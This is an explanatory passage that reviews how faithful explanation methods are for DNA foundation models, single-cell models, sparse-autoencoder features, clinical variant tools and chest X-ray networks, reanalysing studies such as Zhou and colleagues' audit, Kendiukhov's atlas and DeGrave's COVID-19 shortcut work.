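Researchers used only one explanation method in 86% of the papers. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection, and most presented only one to three successful examples. About 100 papers (2.81%) used laboratory experiments to check the explanations. The search terms also covered proteins and gene-activity data, so these figures are not limited to DNA models.

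Zhou and colleagues then ran their own benchmark on five transcription factors. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases, GATA1 to test whether methods can locate a short motif, and SP1 and TBP to test whether methods find the motif or just respond to DNA rich in certain letters. For each factor, they trained versions of DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, which are genomic foundation models (large networks pretrained on DNA).

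They explained the predictions with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position alters the model's predictions at other positions. The average rank correlation between two methods ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME.

These correlations cover every letter in the sequence. A CTCF motif takes up only 19 of 512 letters, so most of the ranked letters may hardly affect the prediction, and their order could be mostly noise. The 20 highest-scoring letters are more informative. Zhou and colleagues compared these top-20 lists between pairs of methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of letters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with an average index of 0.494.

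The best pair of methods agreed on about two thirds of each list of 20 letters. Two such lists that share 13 letters contain 27 different letters, which gives an index of 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions, but the index divides the shared letters by all the different letters in both lists, not by the length of one list. Two random lists would score about 0.02. Other pairs did worse than the best one. All five methods explained the same predictions by the same models, so the differences must come from the methods themselves. A single method is therefore a poor basis for a biological claim, even if none of them is wrong.

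They also compared the attributions with known binding sites from the UniBind database. In each sequence, they found the motif-length stretch with the highest total attribution and calculated the fraction of the motif it covered. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median fraction was above 0.5 for CTCF and between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1. For SP1 and TBP, nearly every sequence scored close to zero with every method.

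### What random attributions would score

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, reanalysed the benchmark and pointed out that these recovery scores need to be compared with the level expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with random scores, but did not do so for motif recovery.

The chance level follows from counting. Suppose a sequence has *N* letters and contains a motif of length *L*. A random stretch of length *L* can start at *N* − *L* + 1 places. One of these matches the motif exactly and covers *L* letters. Two are off by one letter and cover *L* − 1, and so on down to the two that cover a single letter. Provided that the motif isn't too close to an end of the sequence, these overlaps add up to

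$$L + 2\big[(L-1) + (L-2) + \dots + 1\big] = L^2$$

Dividing by the number of starting places gives the average overlap in letters, and dividing by *L* turns it into a fraction of the motif:

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L^2}{L\,(N-L+1)} = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

For CTCF, with a 19-letter motif in a 512-letter sequence, the chance level is 19/494 = 0.0385. For MAX, with a 10-letter motif, it is 10/503 = 0.0199. Random attributions would therefore score almost twice as high on CTCF as on MAX. Across the 268 transcription factors that Han and Kim examined, it ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427.

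Motifs also tend to lie near the middle of the sequence, because researchers centre each sequence on a region of binding. Han and Kim estimated a second chance level that allows for this, which is 0.0697 for CTCF. They then rescaled the recovery score *s* so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect recovery:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

For CTCF, a recovery of 0.586 becomes (0.586 − 0.0697)/(1 − 0.0697) = 0.555. These are the results for all five factors, using integrated gradients:

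| Factor | Motif length | Recovery | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.586 | 0.0697 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.502 | 0.0443 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.339 | 0.0364 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.013 | 0.0531 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.009 | 0.0478 | −0.041 |

Recovery for a single sequence is usually close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.502 means that the attributions recovered the motif in about half of the sequences.

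Han and Kim report these figures in two tables with conflicting captions. According to one caption, the figures come from Han and Kim's own models, but according to the other, the figures in the first table are corrected versions of the audit's results. The figures almost certainly come from Han and Kim's models. Han and Kim separately estimated from a plot in the audit that its recovery for GATA1 was 13.3 times the simple chance level, which works out at about 0.29, not 0.502.

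### The changed verdict on GATA1

Han and Kim conclude that correcting for chance overturns the audit's classification of the five factors. They say the audit reported good recovery for CTCF and MAX, poor recovery for GATA1 and almost none for SP1 and TBP. In their own results, GATA1 comes second, ahead of MAX. They also found that GATA1 was a poor choice for a test of short motifs. Zhou and colleagues had put its motif at about six letters, but every GATA1 motif in their data has 11, one more than the motifs for MAX.

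The result for GATA1 changed mainly because Han and Kim used different models, whose attributions recovered the GATA1 motif more often. The correction didn't cause the change, since GATA1 also ranks second in the uncorrected column and the correction lowers its score only from 0.502 to 0.479. The audit had not found good recovery for MAX either, since its medians for MAX and GATA1 fell in the same range.

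Han and Kim also divided the audit's recovery values by the simple chance levels, getting 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1, which makes the three look equally good. But putting the same values into the formula for the corrected score gives about 0.57 for CTCF, 0.29 for MAX and 0.28 for GATA1. The ratio is misleading because the chance levels are so small. A method that finds the motif in fewer than a third of the sequences is much better than chance, but a biologist using it would still miss most of the binding sites.

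The correction matters more for SP1 and TBP, because it shows that the attributions did no better than random ones. Without it, a score of 0.01 might look like weak recovery. The slightly negative scores are too close to zero to mean that the attributions avoided the motif.

### Models that did not need the motif

Zhou and colleagues interpreted the results for SP1 and TBP as a failure of the explanations. Han and Kim argue that the models could make their predictions with little use of the motif, in which case faithful attributions should not highlight it.

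Each model was compared with a simple classifier that counts short combinations of DNA letters and ignores where they occur. The full model's AUC was 0.319 higher than the simple classifier's for CTCF, but only 0.094 higher for SP1 and 0.095 higher for TBP. A network can therefore do nearly as well on SP1 and TBP by learning which short combinations are common near binding sites, without recognising the motif itself.

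The models also gave high scores to completely random DNA. The TBP model gave it an average score of 0.983, compared with 0.745 for real binding regions, and the SP1 model gave it 0.946, compared with 0.917. These two models don't require the motif to predict binding. However, the MAX model scored random DNA at 0.861 and real binding regions at 0.873, and its attributions often found the motif. A high score on random DNA therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores the motif when one is present.

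In a deletion test, Han and Kim masked letters in order of their attribution scores and compared the effect with masking letters in random order. Masking by attribution score had the larger effect, by 1.02 standard deviations for SP1 and 1.19 for TBP. The attributions had identified letters that the models relied on, although those letters were not in the motif. We would expect this result from a reasonably faithful explanation of a model that has learned a shortcut.

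Han and Kim matched the negative examples to the positive ones on the proportion of Gs and Cs, and a classifier that used only this proportion was barely better than guessing, so the shortcut is more subtle than a high GC content. SP1 and TBP were chosen for the audit as GC-rich and AT-rich cases, but the sequences for both are about 58% G and C, because the DNA around TBP's AT-rich motif usually isn't rich in A and T itself.

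On this evidence, most of the failure for SP1 and TBP comes from the models and their training task. To fix it, researchers would have to choose negative examples that make the motif necessary for classification, such as real binding regions with only the motif scrambled.

### Why the deletion test failed for CTCF

CTCF had the best motif recovery of the five factors but the worst deletion result, −0.13. Han and Kim traced the poor deletion result to their masking method, which replaced letters with N, the standard symbol for an unknown letter. They found that a sequence made entirely of Ns scored 0.596, above the model's 0.5 threshold for binding, so the model predicted CTCF binding even when every letter was masked.

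The curve also rose when it should have fallen. On a sample of 200 sequences, the average score fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 letters were replaced with Ns. It then rose to 0.767 at 128 letters, above the score for the intact sequences, before settling at 0.596. The model evidently treated some patterns of Ns as evidence of binding, so the area under this curve can't measure faithfulness.

This is a failure of the measure, and running the model once on a fully masked sequence would have revealed it. Deletion is much easier to interpret for MAX, where the fully masked score was only 0.032. The problem may not affect the audit's own CTCF results, because Zhou and colleagues used different models and saw the predicted probability drop steeply on Nucleotide Transformer v3.

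Tokenisation causes a further problem when researchers compare models. HyenaDNA reads one letter at a time, but DNABERT-2 first groups common runs of letters into units called tokens. Replacing one letter in the middle of a token breaks it up, so the model receives a differently divided sequence as well as a missing letter. Han and Kim counted the tokens in random 512-letter sequences:

| Letters masked | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 | All |
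|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in DNABERT-2 | 111.5 | 142.3 | 186.2 | 253.1 | 445.9 | 514 |
| Tokens in HyenaDNA | 513 | 513 | 513 | 513 | 513 | 513 |

Once the deletion test has changed 50 letters, DNABERT-2 processes 67% more tokens. Some of the drop in its score may come from this increase, regardless of which letters the attributions ranked highest. This makes good and bad attributions look more alike, and deletion scores for DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA are therefore not comparable.

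### A more careful test of DNABERT-2

In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) avoided this problem by masking whole tokens. They compared DNABERT-2 with a convolutional network that reads single letters, and removed the same number of letters from both models' inputs at each step.

The explanations of DNABERT-2 came from AttnLRP, which passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer, much as DeepLIFT does, but with rules for attention. Those of the convolutional network came from an older version of the same method. One task was to recognise human promoters, the regions where cells start reading genes, and the other was to recognise enhancers in fruit flies.

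Removing the highest-ranked parts of the sequence generally lowered DNABERT-2's score by more than the convolutional network's. Removing up to 20% of the sequence, starting with the lowest-ranked parts, had little effect on either. This is good evidence that the rankings carry information about the models. But the larger drop doesn't show that DNABERT-2's explanations are more faithful, because DNABERT-2 may be more sensitive to missing letters.

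AttnLRP also assigned the largest scores to two marker tokens at the start and end of the sequence, which don't represent DNA. Kurth and colleagues removed these scores and rescaled the rest. This is reasonable when looking for motifs, but the resulting map omits a substantial part of the method's explanation of the prediction.

Every pattern that TF-MoDISco extracted from the DNABERT-2 attributions matched a known motif in the JASPAR database. The match for promoters is not strong confirmation, because the motif was rich in G and C and so were the promoter sequences, at 62% compared with 48% for the negative examples. A model that only measured this difference could also produce GC-rich patterns, which might well match a GC-rich motif in the database. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that the matches could be "spurious motifs or context patterns". They could check this by testing the model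 on promoters and negative examples with equal proportions of G and C.

Kurth and colleagues' results are more encouraging than those of the audit by Zhou and colleagues, but they don't contradict it. Kurth and colleagues tested whether the patterns they found resembled any known motif. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the attributions located a particular binding site in each sequence, which is much harder to do by chance.

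### Equally accurate models, different attributions

Han and Kim also trained their models several times with different random seeds. The first three runs for GATA1 gave corrected scores of 0.491, 0.482 and 0.487, so GATA1 looked like the most stable of the five factors. Two more runs gave 0.316 and 0.271. Validation AUC stayed within 0.004, so a user could not have told from the models' accuracy that the attributions had changed.

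For CTCF, five runs ranged from 0.503 to 0.678. The three runs for MAX ranged from 0.276 to 0.326, close to the two low GATA1 runs, so GATA1's second place depends partly on which run a researcher uses. The gap between CTCF and the two factors at chance level is about 0.6, far too large for the variation between runs to explain.

The variation could come from the models, if some rely on the motif more than others, or from integrated gradients. Scrambling the motif in each sequence could distinguish the two. If the predictions of the low-scoring models then fall less than those of the high-scoring models, the models differ in how much they rely on the motif.

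A single trained model is weak evidence for a claim about biology. Avsec and colleagues trained five BPNet models on different parts of their data and found the same motifs and the same 10.5-letter pattern in all of them. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although a bias in the measurements could still affect all five models.

### Faithful but wrong, and inverted

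Explanations can also fail when researchers use a model on data from a different experiment. Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Validating Interpretability in siRNA Efficacy Prediction*, studied networks that predict how well a small interfering RNA (siRNA), a short piece of RNA that is 19 letters long here, will silence a gene. Several approved drugs are siRNAs. Researchers use attributions to decide which letters to change to design a better siRNA.

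Khodagholi and Yousefi wanted a test that researchers could run before they act on these attributions. It takes the three positions with the largest gradients, replaces each letter with the three alternatives in turn, and averages the size of the change in the prediction:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b \neq x_i} \big|f(x) - f(x^{i \to b})\big|$$

It then compares the result with 50 random sets of three positions that contain the same letters. The letters are matched because changing a G, for example, might strongly affect the model's output wherever it occurs. An explanation passes if the top three positions have a larger effect in more than half of the sequences and the difference is statistically significant.

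They used four datasets and trained five models on each. The attributions passed in 19 of 20 cases when they tested the models on held-out data from the same dataset. A network with random weights failed, as it should. But the results were very different when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Sequences where the top positions had a larger effect |
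|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | Mix | 0.773 | 98.5% |
| Mix | Taka | 0.497 | 97.5% |
| Taka | Hu | 0.490 | 9.5% |

The model trained on Mix was no better than guessing on Taka, but its attributions still identified the positions it was most sensitive to. Khodagholi and Yousefi call this "faithful-but-wrong". The model had learned to rely most on the first four letters, whereas models trained on Taka rely most on letters 9 to 11. Taka contains 702 siRNAs that target the same reporter gene. Its researchers measured the gene's protein product, while most of the other data come from RNA measurements. The error comes from applying the model to a different kind of experiment, so improving the explanation would not fix it.

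The model trained on Taka was also no better than guessing on Hu, but this time the attributions were wrong about the model too. In over 90% of the sequences, changing the top three positions affected the prediction less than changing the random ones. The attribution method is at fault, because the comparison uses only the model's own predictions. One possible cause is that the network also receives features calculated from the sequence, such as its proportion of Gs and Cs. A mutation changes these features, but the gradient calculation holds them fixed.

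Khodagholi and Yousefi consider these inverted attributions the most dangerous result, because researchers who followed them would change the wrong letters. But a model with an AUC of 0.490 is useless for designing siRNAs regardless of its attributions, so researchers should first check its accuracy on the new kind of data. If it is accurate enough, they can use in silico mutagenesis instead of the gradient, since an siRNA of 19 letters has only 57 possible single-letter changes. They would still need laboratory experiments to find out whether any of those changes makes a better drug.

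## Do the internal features of genomic models explain their predictions?

Attribution methods score the letters of the input. Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes between the DNA and the prediction. Probes and sparse autoencoders can show what biological information this activity contains, but researchers need a further experiment to show that the prediction depends on that information.

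### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a DNA model represents splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins RNA. She records the activity *h* at many positions, labels each position as a splice site or not, and fits

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability. If *p* is accurate for new positions, the activity contains information about splice sites in a form that a simple classifier can read.

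A network may ignore information that a probe can read from its layers. For example, a network's last layer might hold two numbers: $h_1$, which rises with the proportion of Gs and Cs, and $h_2$, which rises with the length of the DNA fragment. If the output is $h_1$, the length has no effect on the prediction, but a probe can still read it perfectly from $h_2$. If longer fragments tended to have more Gs and Cs, a probe could also use that correlation to estimate the length from $h_1$ alone.

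### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only detect concepts that the researcher has labels for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find patterns in the first network's activity without labels. Researchers use it because individual activation values are hard to interpret. A network can represent more concepts than it has activation values by giving each concept its own pattern across many values, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. This is called superposition, and the autoencoder is meant to separate the patterns.

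Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Each layer of Geneformer produces 1,152 numbers for every gene in a cell. The autoencoder turns them into 4,608 feature values, keeps the 32 largest, sets the rest to zero and tries to rebuild the original numbers:

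$$z = \text{TopK}_{32}\big(W_e(h - \mu) + b\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, z + \mu$$

Here μ is the average activity, and training makes $\hat h$ as close to *h* as possible. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that give it the highest values.

The autoencoders captured only 77–85% of the variance in Geneformer's activity, and a prediction could depend on the rest. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) addresses this problem in language models by feeding the rebuilt activity $\hat h$ into the remaining layers in place of the original *h*. If the predictions stay about as good, the features together preserve the information the predictions depend on. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that this test doesn't show whether any single feature is interpretable or has a causal role.

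### Switching a feature off

To test a single feature, a researcher runs the model twice, once normally and once with the feature removed from the activity:

$$h' = h - z_j d_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value and $d_j$ is its pattern, a column of $W_d$. The remaining layers then compute a new output. If the output changes, it depends on the feature. In the two-number example, removing $h_2$ would leave the output unchanged, which would show that the model does not use $h_2$ even though a probe can read it. Researchers can run the same experiment with a probe by removing the pattern *w* that it reads.

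Switching features off has the same weaknesses as covering parts of an X-ray. It can miss redundant features and feed later layers activity unlike any they received in training. It therefore helps to compare the result with the effect of removing random features of similar size.

### Features in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genomic foundation model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026), its internal activity includes features associated with transcription factor binding sites, elements of protein structure, and the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene's RNA that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out). Other features correspond to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

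The feature analysis came from a collaboration with Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that such methods work because it offers to interpret scientific models for their developers. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that the team trained autoencoders on several layers and focused on layer 26 of 32 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. This is a sensible way to find recognisable features, but it favours features that seem plausible.

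The team then compared the features with existing genome annotations, using a version of the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that lie inside annotated regions, and recall is the share of annotated regions where the feature is active. A feature with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9 would score 0.85. The matches included features for protein-coding DNA, for RNA molecules that help to build proteins, and for two common shapes in folded proteins (helices and sheets). The matches to protein shapes are striking because Evo 2 receives only DNA letters as input.

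*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the prophage feature on other genomes. In some, the feature was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 overall, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. The single feature therefore does nearly as well as a purpose-built classifier, but users can't rely on it in every genome.

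These results concern what Evo 2's activity contains, so a feature could match prophages perfectly and still have no influence on the model's score for a human variant. The closest work to an intervention is steering, in which researchers change features to influence the DNA that Evo 2 generates. Goodfire describes this work as early-stage.

### 82,525 features and their annotations

The atlas of Geneformer and scGPT includes such an intervention. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 cells through Geneformer and trained an autoencoder with 4,608 features for each of its 18 layers, or 82,944 features in all. All but 419 were active in a held-out sample, leaving 82,525. This total mostly reflects the size Kendiukhov chose for the autoencoders. The features come from 18 layers with 1,152 numbers each, so the total doesn't support the paper's claim that Geneformer packs "at least 82,525 biological concepts"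 into 1,152 numbers.

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest values and checked whether they shared an entry in any of five biological databases more often than chance would predict. For example, one feature's top genes included several that control cell division. At least one such annotation applied to 52.4% of the live features in Geneformer and 31.0% of 24,527 in scGPT.

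An annotation shows that a feature groups related genes. A model can learn such groups from co-expression alone, since genes in the same pathway are often active in the same cells. Regulatory logic is more specific and has a direction, because a given transcription factor raises or lowers the activity of particular target genes.

Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and compared the average change in output at genes that fit the annotation with the average change at all other genes:

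$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{mean change at matching genes}|}{|\text{mean change at other genes}|}$$

The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. This is good evidence that Geneformer's output depends on these features in a way that roughly fits their labels.

The exact ratios are less informative. The labels come from the genes where a feature is most active, and switching off a feature has a direct effect only where it was active, so we would expect a ratio above 1. Increases and decreases at other genes can also cancel out in the average. The most specific feature scored 114.5 because the mean change at other genes was only 0.002, but individual genes may have changed much more.

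For scGPT the median was 0.98, so switching off a feature affected matching genes no more than others. But Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' gene-activity values and gave every gene a value of 1 instead, so we can learn little from this result about how scGPT handles real cells.

### The test for regulatory logic

The next test used data from a laboratory screen of K562 leukaemia cells, in which a technique called CRISPRi turned down one chosen gene at a time. For each of 48 transcription factors, Kendiukhov ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and found the features whose values differed from those in untreated cells. Kendiukhov then checked whether the top genes of these features included more of the factor's known targets, as listed in the TRRUST database, than expected by chance.

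Turning down a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested, which were these 48 factors and 52 other genes. But the responding features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 factors (6.2%), while Kendiukhov had set 30% as the criterion for success. If the threshold for a match was the usual 5%, chance alone would produce two or three matches.

To test whether K562 cells were too uniform to train a good autoencoder, Kendiukhov trained new ones on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. Five factors passed, but none was among the original three, which looks more like noise than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself.

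That conclusion goes too far, because the second run changed only the autoencoder. The test still used 20 cells per factor and a database that lists only a fraction of the true targets, and in the original run a typical treatment changed only two or three features. The test failed to find regulatory logic, but this doesn't show that there is none. A useful control would run the same check on the measured gene activity of the treated cells. If those measurements didn't match the database either, no model could be expected to pass.

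### Following effects from one feature to another

In a follow-up, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, switched off features and measured how the features in later layers changed. The main experiment used 120 well-annotated Geneformer features and 200 cells. For each pair of features, the effect size was

$$d = \frac{\text{mean change in the later feature}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}$$

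A pair counted as a link if *d* was above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change had the same direction in more than 70% of cells. These criteria gave 52,116 links. For example, removing a DNA-repair feature in the first layer strongly reduced a later feature for the machinery that separates chromosomes (*d* = −3.47).

In 80.1% of the links, removing the earlier feature lowered the later one. Kendiukhov calls these links "inhibitory", which is confusing because the earlier feature had been supporting the later one.

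The links show causal effects within Geneformer, which annotations alone could not, but their biological meaning is less certain. When both linked features had annotations, they shared at least one 52.9% of the time. Kendiukhov considers this far above chance but doesn't calculate a chance level. The features switched off were those with the richest annotations, so they might often share one with a randomly chosen feature too. With the mixed-tissue autoencoders, which covered only four layers, the figure was 68.8% for K562 cells and 68.5% for cells from other tissues. Geneformer was the same throughout, so the figure depends heavily on which autoencoder is used.

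Kendiukhov also turned the links into predictions about genes, such as "turning down gene A lowers gene B", and compared 282,250 of them with the laboratory screen. The predicted direction was right in 56.4% of cases, and the predicted and measured sizes of the changes had a correlation of 0.038. For 36 of 599 genes (6.0%), the predicted targets were overrepresented among the genes that responded, at a threshold where about 30 would be expected by chance.

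Even 56.4% may be no better than chance, because chance is 50% only if increases and decreases are equally common. Suppose 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases. Predictions unrelated to the measurements would then have the right direction in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases.

This last comparison tests the model against biology, so a poor result doesn't mean that the links are wrong about Geneformer.

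### Nine features and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, examines what a classifier relies on to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood. This DNA consists of short fragments from dying cells. The classifier is built on Pleiades, a foundation model from the company Prima Mente that takes these fragments as input along with their methylation, small chemical tags that affect gene activity. Prima Mente trained the classifier using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

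Probes could accurately read both methylation and fragment length from the last layer of Pleiades. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so a team with only the probes might well have concluded that the Alzheimer's classifier used methylation. Because probes show only what information is accessible, Goodfire also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. They then used gradients to identify nine features that accounted for most of the classification performance, all of which were strongly correlated with fragment length.

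This is better evidence than a probe provides that the classifier uses the features, because the gradients are computed through the classifier. But gradients can miss redundant features, as they did in the toy models. Goodfire does not describe switching off the nine features. A direct test would compare the accuracy lost by doing so with the accuracy lost by removing nine random features. The features might also carry something that is only correlated with length.

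Instead, Goodfire built a simple model from fragment lengths. The team calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They repeatedly resampled the training data and kept the 11 candidates that were selected at least 90% of the time. They then tested the model on 25 people from a second cohort, along with similar models based on methylation and on the types of cell the DNA came from:

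| Measurements used | AUROC (same as AUC) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its interval, 0.56 to 0.95, lies above 0.5. But that range includes both a nearly useless test and an excellent one. It also overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so 25 people are too few to establish that length works better.

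The simple model tests whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's, but not whether Pleiades relies on length. It is a separate model whose inputs were chosen for how well they separated patients from controls, so it could work even if the Pleiades classifier didn't use length. A better test would be whether the two models misclassify the same people, or whether the Pleiades classifier's predictions change when it receives only fragments of similar length.

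It is also unclear why fragment length would predict the disease. DNA in cells is wound around protein spools, and one spool with its connecting DNA leaves a fragment of about 167 letters. Shorter fragments could reflect which cells are dying and how. They could also reflect how the samples were collected, in which case fragment length would be the counterpart of the chest drain. Goodfire says that interpretability can't distinguish disease biology from "artifacts of data collection".

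The second cohort's samples were collected separately, so a quirk found only in the first cohort should not have helped the model there, but the model could still have relied on a difference between patients and controls that both cohorts shared. It was at chance on a Parkinson's dataset (0.51), which suggests that it isn't simply detecting any disease of the nervous system. A larger study in which all samples were handled the same way would be more convincing than further analysis of Pleiades.

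### EVEE: from probe outputs to prose

ClinVar is a public database of genetic variants and their effects on health. About 2 million of its 4.2 million variants are labeled "of uncertain significance", which gives a doctor little to act on. EVEE, a website that Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic released in April 2026, offers a prediction and a written explanation for all 4.2 million. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the three steps used to produce them.

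A probe trained on Evo 2's activity first produces the pathogenicity score, which predicts whether the variant causes disease. Separately trained probes predict known biological annotations, such as splice sites and parts of proteins. EVEE runs these probes on the reference and variant sequences and records the differences as a disruption profile. A language model then writes an explanation based on the profile, the pathogenicity score and information about the gene.

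*EVEE* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues) reports an AUROC of 0.997 for the pathogenicity probe on 839,000 ClinVar variants. But some ClinVar labels may partly rest on earlier prediction software, because laboratories commonly classify variants using the ACMG/AMP guidelines, which accept computed predictions as one kind of evidence. *OtoVCE* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2026), for instance, applies these guidelines to hearing loss with six such predictors among the inputs.

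A new model that resembles the old predictors could therefore score well partly by agreeing with them. The resemblance can be indirect. According to *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, REVEL, a widely used predictor, is not independent of evidence about conservation (how little a stretch of DNA has changed during evolution). Evo 2 was trained on genomes from many species, so it probably captures conservation too.

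It is unclear how many labels this affects, or how much it raises the 0.997. The dataset in *EVEE* (2026) would help to find out, because it lists scores from REVEL and other predictors beside the ClinVar labels. Laboratory measurements of variants avoid the problem, and Pearce and colleagues report that the probe also works on such data for four genes, including *BRCA1*.

Goodfire used a language model to rate the written explanations for 154 well-reviewed ClinVar variants on coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. Explanations based on the disruption profiles averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written only from basic information about the variant. However, a more detailed explanation may score higher on specificity whether or not the detail is relevant.

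All three criteria concern the text and the biology. None of them asks whether the pathogenicity score depended on the disruptions that the text describes, and the design of EVEE gives no guarantee that it did. In simplified form, with *g* for the pathogenicity probe and $p_j$ for the probe for annotation *j*, EVEE computes

$$\text{score} = g(h_{\text{var}},\, h_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{disruption}_j = p_j(h_{\text{var}}) - p_j(h_{\text{ref}})$$

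The score and the disruption profile both use Evo 2's activity, but the score is calculated without the disruptions. If someone replaced *g* with random numbers, the disruption profile would stay the same. The text might change, because the language model also receives the score, but only to fit the new score to the same disruptions. Glama's *get variant disruptions*, the code of a tool for querying EVEE, ranks the disruptions by how much each annotation changed, not by how much each one affected the score.

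Suppose a variant lies in a highly conserved position and also slightly weakens a splice site. The pathogenicity probe might respond only to the conservation, while the largest disruption is in splicing. The text would then attribute the disease to faulty splicing. That might be the true cause in the patient, and a judge would rate the text highly, but it would be wrong about why the pathogenicity score was high.

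EVEE's pathogenicity score comes from a probe that nobody reads directly, so Goodfire's term "interpretable-by-design" doesn't fit it. Goodfire tells users to treat the explanations as hypotheses for experts to review, and they may well be useful in that way for studying biology. To test whether they also explain the score, a researcher could remove the pattern that the splice-site probe detects in Evo 2's activity and recompute the score. If the explanation attributes the harm to splicing but the score barely falls, the explanation is probably unfaithful for that variant.

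## Do heat maps on medical images show what the model used?

A model's shortcut can be easier to recognise in an X-ray than in DNA, because anyone can see that the lettering in the corner of the image is not part of the disease. Heat maps have therefore exposed some faults in medical models, most famously in networks for detecting COVID-19.

### How researchers caught the COVID-19 shortcuts

In 2020, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays almost perfectly. The groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of ChestX-ray14. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as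 the style of lettering, predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the earlier groups and found that most of the networks' performance came from such shortcuts.

The first evidence of a problem came from testing the networks on images from other hospitals, without any heat maps. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a thesis with a fuller account of the study, reports that a network trained on the rebuilt dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but 0.76 on images from a region of Spain. For a network trained on the Spanish images, the AUC fell from 0.995 on new Spanish images to 0.70 on images from the rebuilt dataset. The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5), and the second lost more.

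These results did not identify the shortcuts or even prove that there were any. COVID-19 might have looked different in the two sets of patients, so DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test counting only those Spanish patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist, and the gap remained.

The team then used heat maps to identify features the model might be using. They computed the maps with expected gradients, using X-rays of patients without COVID-19 as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

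To test the side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a COVID-19 X-ray and one without COVID-19. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only about four raised it more. The estimate for the positive image fell only to about 99%. Similar swaps on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the networks used the markers throughout the dataset. This experiment is much better evidence than the heat maps, but the team might not have known what to swap without them.

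Several of the groups that built the original networks had also looked at heat maps. According to DeGrave, each group published one to three maps and reported no shortcuts. Those few maps may have happened to look sensible, or the groups may not have thought a highlighted corner was important.

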